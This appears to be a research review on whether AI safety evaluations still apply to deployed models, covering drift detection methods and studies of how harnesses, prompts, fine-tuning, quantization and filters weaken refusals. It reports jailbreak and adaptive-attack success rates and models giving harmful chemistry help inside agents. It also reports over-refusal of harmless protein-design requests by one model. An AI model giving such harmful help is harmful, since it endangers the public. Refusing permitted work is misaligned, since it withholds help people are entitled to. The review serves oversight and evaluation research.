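Someone who relies on a safety evaluation needs to know that it describes the system they are using, and even a perfect record of revisions to the documents wouldn't show this. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a link between the evaluation and the system in use at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven services that host models, often models made by other companies. They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to each API.

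| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to call a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in release notes | 2 of 9 |
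| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish substantial safety results, so the gaps lower in the table do not mean that they skip testing. They announce new models and price changes more consistently than changes to the behavior of existing models. The paper gives two different counts of the companies that document behavior changes at all, four of the nine in its text and three in the score beside it.

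DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available for nineteen months and moved it through ten releases, which it documented in dated release notes. A customer could use those dates to work out roughly when an old test result had stopped applying. Without the notes, the customer would have had to notice a change in the replies.

Changes to chat apps are harder to track. Seven of the companies run a chat app alongside an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the app uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

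### The chain-of-custody test

Abraham and Bucknall apply the idea of a chain of custody to safety evaluations. In a criminal case, this record lets a court confirm that a piece of evidence is the one the police collected. For safety evaluations, they test whether an outsider can connect the model identifier that an API returns, the snapshot that the developer evaluated, and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

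OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores for several categories of harmful request, under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The snapshots available through the API have dated names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wants to check one cannot tell from the card which snapshot to test.

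OpenAI could repair this link by adding a line to the card, but the auditor would still have to rely on the identifier in the API response, which is the provider's own statement about what it served. No public mechanism lets the auditor confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones OpenAI tested.

The companies also don't link their safeguards to specific policies. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, as do the equivalent policies at the other eight companies. An auditor who finds that GPT-5 now answers a question it used to decline cannot tell from these documents whether the safeguard has failed or OpenAI has decided to allow the answer.

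Anthropic came closest to passing. It documents model identifiers that always refer to the same snapshot, and it states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit for naming the evaluated model, because some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that a customer who reruns those tests on the released model should not expect the same numbers.

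Anthropic's zero on the next step depends on how one reads the test. Under the scoring guide, the test is whether an outsider can use public information to connect an API model to a published evaluation. A fixed identifier and a system card that names the model would seem to largely meet that test. Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to verify that the served system is identical to the tested one. No company meets that standard, so the score of zero out of nine is sound on the stricter reading, but it obscures a real difference between a company that names its snapshot and one that gives only a family name.

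One person assigned all the scores. A separate audit then checked them against the evidence, but nobody else scored the companies independently. The scores also reflect only what was visible from outside the companies during the study. Meta's API was partly closed to new users at the time. A company with excellent internal records would get no credit for them.

### Hosts, and limits on outside testing

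A model's refusal rate and retirement date can also depend on which service hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters, so a refusal rate measured on one may be wrong for the other. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, so a customer could have kept using it there for another 143 days.

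Two hosts show that better disclosure is feasible. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which none of the other six discloses. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so any change to them produces a different code. An evaluator who notes the hash can later confirm that Replicate is serving exactly what they tested. The big developers do not offer outsiders anything equivalent.

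Without such a link, outsiders could try to rerun the safety tests themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict this, or could plausibly be used to. Cohere, which scored highest overall for transparency, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which might or might not cover independent safety tests. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher is not a commercial rival, but would still have to rely on the company interpreting its terms generously.

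## What repeated measurement of deployed systems shows

Outsiders who can run safety tests can check for drift without a developer's help by sending a system the same requests on two dates and comparing the replies. Few researchers have done this for safeguards, but in a mid-2026 biology test, three of the four leading models tested twice had changed substantially within eight weeks.

### The same biology requests, weeks apart

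*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 biology requests that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public. Of these, 249 are for information that could contribute to a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses, which a developer might reasonably discuss with vetted scientists. A model should answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions close to dangerous topics. Without these, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

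The researchers send each request ten times, without follow-up questions or jailbreak attempts. If the API reports that it blocked the reply, they record a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for. A useful answer with warnings counts as an answer, while generic information that avoids the question counts as a refusal.

The team tested 52 models between April and June 2026, then retested four of them on July 2 with the same requests and grading. The table shows what share of the 398 dangerous requests each model refused.

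| Model | Date of first run | First run | July 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 11 | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 11 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | May 12 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |

Scores on the harmless requests changed by at most about 2 points for each of the four models. Gemini ranked last at refusing dangerous requests in May and second in July.

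The three large shifts are very unlikely to be noise. Each run produced 3,980 replies to the dangerous requests, so random variation between replies should rarely move a score by more than about two points. The graders are also hosted models, so they could have changed between the two runs. Such a change can't explain Gemini's rise, because nearly all of its July refusals came from the API and never reached the graders. For it to explain the shifts in GPT-5.5 and Grok, at least two of the three graders, each from a different company, would have had to become more lenient at about the same time.

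Two measurements can't show when a change happened or how often such changes occur. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built the test, states that scores change "from one day to the next", but the paper's reruns came five to seven weeks after the first runs. (The summary also lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the rerun models, while the paper lists GPT-5.5.) The results also don't show that every customer experienced the same change, because a provider might treat an account that has sent thousands of questions about pathogens more strictly than other accounts.

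### How Gemini's refusals changed

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from the API; the model itself wrote replies that declined or avoided the request. By July, API-level refusals had risen to almost 100%. This must be a share of refusals, not of all requests, because Gemini still answered about a quarter of the dangerous requests.

In an API-level refusal, the provider's software stops the exchange and returns a code with a reason such as "content filter". Google therefore probably added a filter around the model, or extended an existing one to cover biology. SecureBio also attributes the rise to new API-level refusals. This would be a change to the system around the model, so a description of the model alone could remain accurate while API customers saw different behavior.

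Marshall and colleagues point out that Gemini became safer on this test without refusing more harmless requests. That is encouraging, but the harmless requests are a weak check on side effects because most of the 52 models answer more than 98% of them. Refusals also rose in both groups of dangerous requests. A virologist with a legitimate project may have lost answers to some of the 149 dual-use questions, and the benchmark scores each lost answer as an improvement.

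Google does not appear to have told developers about the change, which made the product safer. In its changelog for the Gemini API, Google (2026) lists new models, retirements and new tools between May 11 and July 2, but no change to biology safeguards or to how Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses requests. Google does use the changelog to announce some changes to models whose names stay the same. In March, for example, it reported that the identifier for Gemini 3 Pro Preview now pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model's page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, dates the latest update to February 2026, three months before the first test. Google may have mentioned the new filter somewhere else.

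Marshall and colleagues cite no announcement for the declines in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 either, and they don't explain the declines. They list the OpenAI model only as "GPT-5.5", so a reader can't tell whether they called a snapshot or an alias.

LatchBio, a biology software company, reported a similar change in a later xAI model, though the evidence is weaker. It found that the version of Grok 4.6 then being served did significantly better on the company's own biosecurity refusal test than versions it had tested earlier under the same name. The company doesn't give the earlier scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

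### When a changed rate contradicts a claim

A biology score can rise by 28 points without making any published statement false. Such a rise is compatible with Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reports broad automated tests, with results such as −0.08% for unjustified refusals, and says that Google expects these results to vary.

Whether a claim stays true depends on how it is worded. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER in May and 52.3% in July. If OpenAI had written in May that the model refuses most of these requests, the claim would still have been true in July, though only just. If it had written "at least two-thirds", the claim would have been false in July.

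A steady average can also hide gaps on particular topics. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the dangerous requests in both runs. But in its first run, it usually answered 10 of the 12 requests on one topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models usually answered all 12. A card that reported only the 95% figure would be accurate but would omit the gap an attacker would most like to find. Improvements on some topics could also offset a new gap on another, so a developer that checks only the overall rate might miss it.

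Good scores on repeated tests also become less informative if developers prepare for the test. SecureBio shares BioTIER with AI developers, who could then train or filter against its exact requests. The team has withheld some requests so that it can detect this. The test covers only single messages in English, so a stable score is weak evidence of how a system handles jailbreaks, longer conversations or other languages.

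### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Repeatedly benchmarking every hosted model would be expensive. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to changes in ChatGPT's behavior over time by running several benchmarks on different versions, which took thousands of queries. The versions were openly different, so the study was not evidence of silent updates, and it is now mainly of historical interest. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

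Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper approach, which looks for any change in a model instead of measuring a particular behavior. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, known as log probabilities. When the researchers asked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter for them, 164 (23%) complied. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

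The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with its log probabilities. If these numbers were perfectly stable, any difference from yesterday's would reveal a change. In practice they fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model, because a server processes requests in batches of varying size and may send them to different hardware. The method therefore compares two groups of replies:

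1. Collect N replies from the first period and N from the second.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a reply doesn't include one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.

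The result is the test statistic S. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods, and there are n tokens, then:

> S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2.

Whether an S of 0.2 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which a permutation test can estimate. The researchers pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two new groups of N, and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the period a reply came from makes no difference, so the original S should look like a typical shuffled one. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.2, p is 0.003, and ordinary fluctuation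 is a poor explanation.

To test log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models by training some further, removing parts of others and adding random noise to the rest. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that repeats 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer replies. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

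### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The team then sent a request every hour to each of 189 endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months in 2025. Endpoints joined and left during that time, so the average one was observed for about 12 weeks. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

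For these alerts, they compared each day's replies with those of the day before, and raised an alert only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule should therefore produce few false alarms but miss many small changes. They did not use p-values because, with 189 endpoints and a test every hour, even a threshold of one in a thousand would produce four or five false alarms a day.

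All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Each host decides how to run these models, so their behavior can change even though the published files stay the same. The researchers saw no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, one on 14 xAI endpoints, and nine on 14 endpoints from Fireworks, which hosts open models.

Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it regularly makes changes. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the 37 changes remain suspected.

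Some of the detected changes were probably harmless. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the host converts tokens into text. A new graphics driver could also set off an alert. The method can't distinguish such a change from a new model, and neither necessarily affects safety.

For safeguards, missing a real change matters more than raising a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues argue that nearly all realistic changes would affect the first token of a reply to "x". That may be right for changes to a model, but many safeguards are separate programs that act only on dangerous requests. If Google did add a biology filter to Gemini, the probabilities after a single harmless letter probably stayed the same. Log-probability tracking could then have missed the largest change in the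 BioTIER reruns while raising alerts about new hardware elsewhere. It works best as a cheap signal to rerun the expensive safety tests, combined with running those tests on a schedule.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, and a provider that returns them now can stop doing so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that needs only the text of the replies.

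It sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model should then always choose its most probable next token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the calculation determine which one the model chooses. Border inputs are sensitive detectors because even a small change to the model can break the tie, making it choose the same token every time.

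The researchers find border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints they surveyed. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to learn its normal mix of answers, and check it later with three more requests.

Three replies to one prompt would prove little, because if two tokens are evenly tied, there is a one in four chance of getting the same token three times in a row. The method therefore uses five prompts where it can. If the model has not changed, the chance that all five give three identical replies is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

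The researchers measure the change with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between each token's old and new share of the replies. If two tokens each had half the replies and one now has all of them, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. On altered copies of nine open models, the method scored about 0.9 on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

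The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They counted a change as lasting only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long, which rules out brief disturbances.

One of the eight matched a public announcement. The hosting company Together AI had recorded in its changelog that on January 29 it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received replies from the new one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that changes at two other hosts may be related to a similar redirection at Together AI, though they have no direct evidence.

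Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and the later estimate rests on only eight events, so the higher rate does not show that providers now change their systems more often.

### Comparing one release with the next

Comparing separately named releases is useful because customers and developers often assume that what was true of one release holds for its successor, much as the makers of derived models reuse the original's model card. Differences between these releases are not silent updates, since developers openly give new releases new names.

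*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested that assumption on four pairs of models that accept both text and images. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, half of them with images. The researchers sent the same prompts to the older and newer model in each pair, and human raters judged how harmful the replies were. An attack counted as a success if it produced harmful content.

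| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different ones for the older models, such as a rate of about 4% for GPT-4o on text-only prompts, where the appendix has 30%. The increases for OpenAI and Anthropic and the decrease for Mistral appear in both sets of figures, but Alibaba's improvement disappears if the main text is right. The group of raters also changed between the two phases, from 17 people to 12, and some pairs compare different kinds of product as well as different generations. The study is fair evidence that a newer model can be easier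 to attack than its predecessor, but the exact sizes of the changes are doubtful.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a more tightly controlled comparison of three Claude models. It uses 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a borderline pathogen, and one from a highly dangerous organism or a toxin. The researchers sent every prompt to each model five times, and three AI judges classified the replies.

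| Share of prompts refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline target | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dangerous target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A description of how Opus 4.5 handles these prompts would have been just as accurate for Opus 4.6 but badly wrong for Opus 4.7. In 703 matched trials, Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered only once where Opus 4.6 had refused. By a paired test, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all the newly refused prompts were about harmless proteins. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so on this test the extra refusals made Opus 4.7 less useful without making it safer.

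Weidener and colleagues doubt that the models' weights explain these refusals. The judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of all refusals by Anthropic's models, which suggests a filter with a few standard responses. The team tested all three versions as Anthropic served them in May 2026, so the table would not show whether Anthropic had changed the filter on Opus 4.5 since releasing it.

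BioTIER supports RefusalBench's finding that Opus 4.7 was unusually cautious, but the two tests differ greatly on how cautious it was. Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of BioTIER's harmless requests, while most other heavily safeguarded Claude models refused between 11% and 14%. The tests define harmless differently, since RefusalBench uses requests for detailed help with designing proteins and BioTIER uses mostly short, conceptual questions about biology. A developer that published either figure as the model's rate of unnecessary refusals, without naming the test, would mislead many readers.

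## Experiments that change one part of a system

Retesting a live service can show that its behavior has changed but rarely why, since the provider may have altered the model, the prompt and the filter in the same week. Experiments that change one part and keep the rest fixed can show a developer which changes are enough to make a published claim false. Most of these experiments use changes that people make for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs or adapting a model to a job, rather than faults that testers insert to judge their tests.

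### One model in five scientific agents

A model becomes an agent when developers embed it in a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and controls when the model runs. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five harnesses for scientific research without changing the models' weights. Using the same 50 requests, they openly asked each bare model and each agent for a way to make a chemical more harmful. They sent each request three times and counted a failure if at least one reply gave harmful help. GPT-5.5 graded the replies.

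| Requests that got harmful help | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, so many of the small differences, including all the decreases, reflect a single request. The large differences reflect more requests. For example, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with one request when used on its own and with 36 when used inside DrugAgent. Combining three tries into one result makes this gap look bigger, but it is also large for single replies, at 1.3% against 50%.

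If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.2 gives harmful help with fewer than 5% of these requests, the claim would be true of the bare model and two of the agents but false of the other three. A claim limited to the bare model would be true, but a chemist who uses DrugAgent would learn very little from it.

The harnesses' effect on scientific ability does not explain their effect on safety. GPT-5.2 scored 62% on 50 hard science questions without a harness. It scored higher inside both STELLA (76%), which left its safety unchanged, and ChemToolAgent (68%), which changed its safety. It scored 28% inside DrugAgent, the least safe of the five.

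A harness also changes several things at once, so holding the model fixed does not show which change caused an effect. The researchers switched off tools in Biomni, and external tools or memory in STELLA, while an automated attacker adapted its requests to the model's replies. The attacker's success rate changed by only a few points. The researchers did not run this test on DrugAgent, which had by far the largest effect on direct requests.

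Adaptive attacks usually worked much better against the agents than against the bare models. This was true even of STELLA and GPT-6-Luna, which had looked stable under direct requests. Simpler rewordings had mixed effects, and some combinations became safer.

### Editing the system prompt

A new system prompt can raise a model's refusal rate in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

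> discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a new prompt raises those rates to 93% and 31%, d′ is still 2, but c falls to −0.5. The developer could truthfully report that the model refuses more harmful requests, but an earlier claim about how often it refuses harmless ones would now be false.

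Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail, and kept the users' requests fixed. Average response bias (c) was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. For a model with a discriminability (d′) of 2.4, close to the study's average, that change in c would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from 4% to 7% of harmless ones. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′.

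*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports an effect of similar size, in which a safety prompt alone cut one model's average compliance with harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. Edits like these could easily make a claim of "at least 80%" false.

The grading is a weak point in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. A small Llama model did most of it, and a person who checked 105 replies from the three most advanced models agreed with its grades on only 69% of them. The study's system prompts also mostly stressed one priority each, while real ones combine many instructions.

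### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and answers made both more likely to produce harmful replies, though the data contained nothing harmful. Later experiments have examined how much and what kind of training this takes.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on just 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. When they updated all the weights, harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained the models on the same examples using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With this method, harmful compliance ended slightly below where it started, at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen.

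The first result overstates the danger to a careful developer, because the training also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, and many developers would have discarded that model. Qwen is more worrying because its refusals dropped sharply while its general knowledge score fell by less than five points.

LoRA does not always protect refusals. With 5,000 examples, harmful compliance reached 44.8% for Llama, though only 9.1% for Qwen. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA on 16 combinations of model and harmless training data, and 15 of the resulting models refused less than before, averaged over seven tests. The losses were at most 5.6 points after training on math and 26 to 44 points after training on Dolly, another set of general instructions. After training on code, the loss was 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Each figure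 comes from a single run, and the paper presents a tool for repairing such losses, so the range is more informative than any one figure.

Seth and colleagues found the mildest of these results, a drop of only 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B after math training, but even that is in dispute. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which also proposes a remedy, reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K math problems, including for that model.

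Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after training on one set of math problems, looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues found a similar split after training a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%, on a test that, judging from those percentages, had about 24 prompts. A claim about fair lending would have been badly wrong after this training, even though a claim about general refusals might still have held.

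The content of the training data matters too. Fraser and colleagues found that a small Llama model was much less harmful when they trained it on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than when they trained it on the original answers. The new material therefore did more damage than fine-tuning itself. Specialist training also doesn't always weaken safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less safe.

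### Quantization

People who run a model on a laptop usually run a quantized copy, often one that rounds each weight to one of sixteen values (4 bits). They may check that the copy still writes well and assume it still refuses the same requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quantized models that keep their text quality also keep refusing requests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed roughly level or rose. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. According to the study's AI judge, refusals changed by no more than 3 points in copies at 5 bits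 or more, all of which used a third format called GGUF.

Kaya (2026) ran a smaller but more careful experiment, with the main tests registered in advance (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4-bit. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognizing harm. Quantization made Qwen2.5-3B comply more often, but only when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. A third model showed no significant change.

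Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which should behave almost exactly like the originals, to see how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. With the opening words supplied, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the changes roughly canceled out, so the overall rates barely moved. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard has weakened.

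Random errors as large as the 4-bit rounding errors had little effect on average, while reversing the real rounding errors reversed the shift. The shift therefore depends on the pattern of the rounding errors and not only on their size, so a safety result for one 4-bit copy may not apply to another with the same file size. This may help explain why Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused less than the original while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy refused more, although the two studies also used different prompts.

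### Filters and languages

Controlled evidence about replacing one filter with another is harder to find. Two experiments tested similar changes, one by retraining filters and the other by moving a filter.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three filter models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Afterward, Granite Guardian's refusal rate had fallen from 85% to zero, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. But the test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for refusal keywords. That is an odd way to test models whose main job is to label requests, and WildGuard's low starting score suggests that the method worked badly. Granite Guardian's replies did become useless, so the study is fair evidence that retraining can break a filter, though it gives little indication of how often this happens.

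*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compares the same filter applied to users' messages, to the model's replies, and to both. The researchers used 1,250 conversations that people had labeled and a larger public set. Users got the most useful answers when only the replies were filtered, but they saw more harmful content than when both were filtered. A developer that stopped filtering users' messages in order to reduce false alarms could therefore make a claim about harmful content false without changing the filter or the model.

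The same claims can also be false in another language. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' safety varied significantly between languages. Fraser and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Kadadekar all ran their own experiments in English, so none of them tested whether an altered model still refused in other languages.

### What each change can falsify

| Change | A claim it can make false | Measured effect | Strength of the evidence |
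|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an agent harness | "The model rarely helps with hazardous chemistry" | From no change to a rise of 70 points under direct requests | Strong that large effects occur; weak on how common they are (one field, 50 requests) |
| Editing the system prompt | "Refuses at least 80% of harmful requests" | About 8 points between prompts that stress answering and refusing, for a typical model | Good on direction across 13 models; weaker on size because of the grading |
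| Fine-tuning all the weights | "This version refuses what the original refused" | Rises of 56 to 69 points in harmful compliance after 100 harmless examples | Strong for two small open models, under harsh training |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | The same | From a slight improvement to a loss of 64.5 points of refusal | Strong that losses occur; sizes vary with the data, model and test |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | "The compressed copy is as safe as the original" | From 68 points less refusal to 10 points less compliance with jailbreaks | Good for small models; the direction is hard to predict |
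| Retraining a filter | "The filter catches most harmful requests" | Refusals down by 30 and 85 points in two filters | Weak: 20 prompts and a crude measure |
| Moving a filter | "Users rarely see harmful replies" | More harmful content reached users with a filter on replies alone than on both sides | Moderate on direction, in single-turn chat |
| Using another language | Any refusal rate that does not name a language | No controlled estimate in these experiments | Indirect |

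Refusal rates stayed about the same after several changes, but the evidence for this is stronger in some experiments than in others. Kaya's 8-bit copy of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 1.3 percentage points less often than the original. The margin of error ran from 3.8 points less to 1 point more, which rules out a large loss of refusals on that test. GPT-5.2 failed on one of 50 direct requests, both inside STELLA and on its own. With so few requests, its true failure rate inside STELLA could be as high as about 10%.

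### From small open models to hosted systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers can alter those freely. The harness study is the main exception, and it offers some hope that newer models are more robust. DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 for GPT-6-Luna.

GPT-6-Luna had a low failure rate, but it explicitly refused only 46% of the direct requests on its own and only 9% inside DrugAgent. A published claim that it refuses such requests would have been wrong in DrugAgent, even though a claim that it rarely gives harmful help would have held. Lee and colleagues could not establish what the other replies contained. If many were failed attempts at harmful chemistry, a model that knew more chemistry might succeed.

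For fine-tuning, the provider's safeguards may matter more than model size. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before, while the small open models they trained on the same data complied with more. OpenAI's log recorded a safety check before the fine-tuned model was made available, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added other protections. But when the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did comply, some of its replies were threatening or abusive in ways they had not seen from the original.

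Size alone does not seem to protect a model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The medical version scored 1.10 points lower at 8 billion parameters and 1.55 points lower at 32 billion. Two pairs cannot establish a trend, and Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether their own results extend to the largest models.

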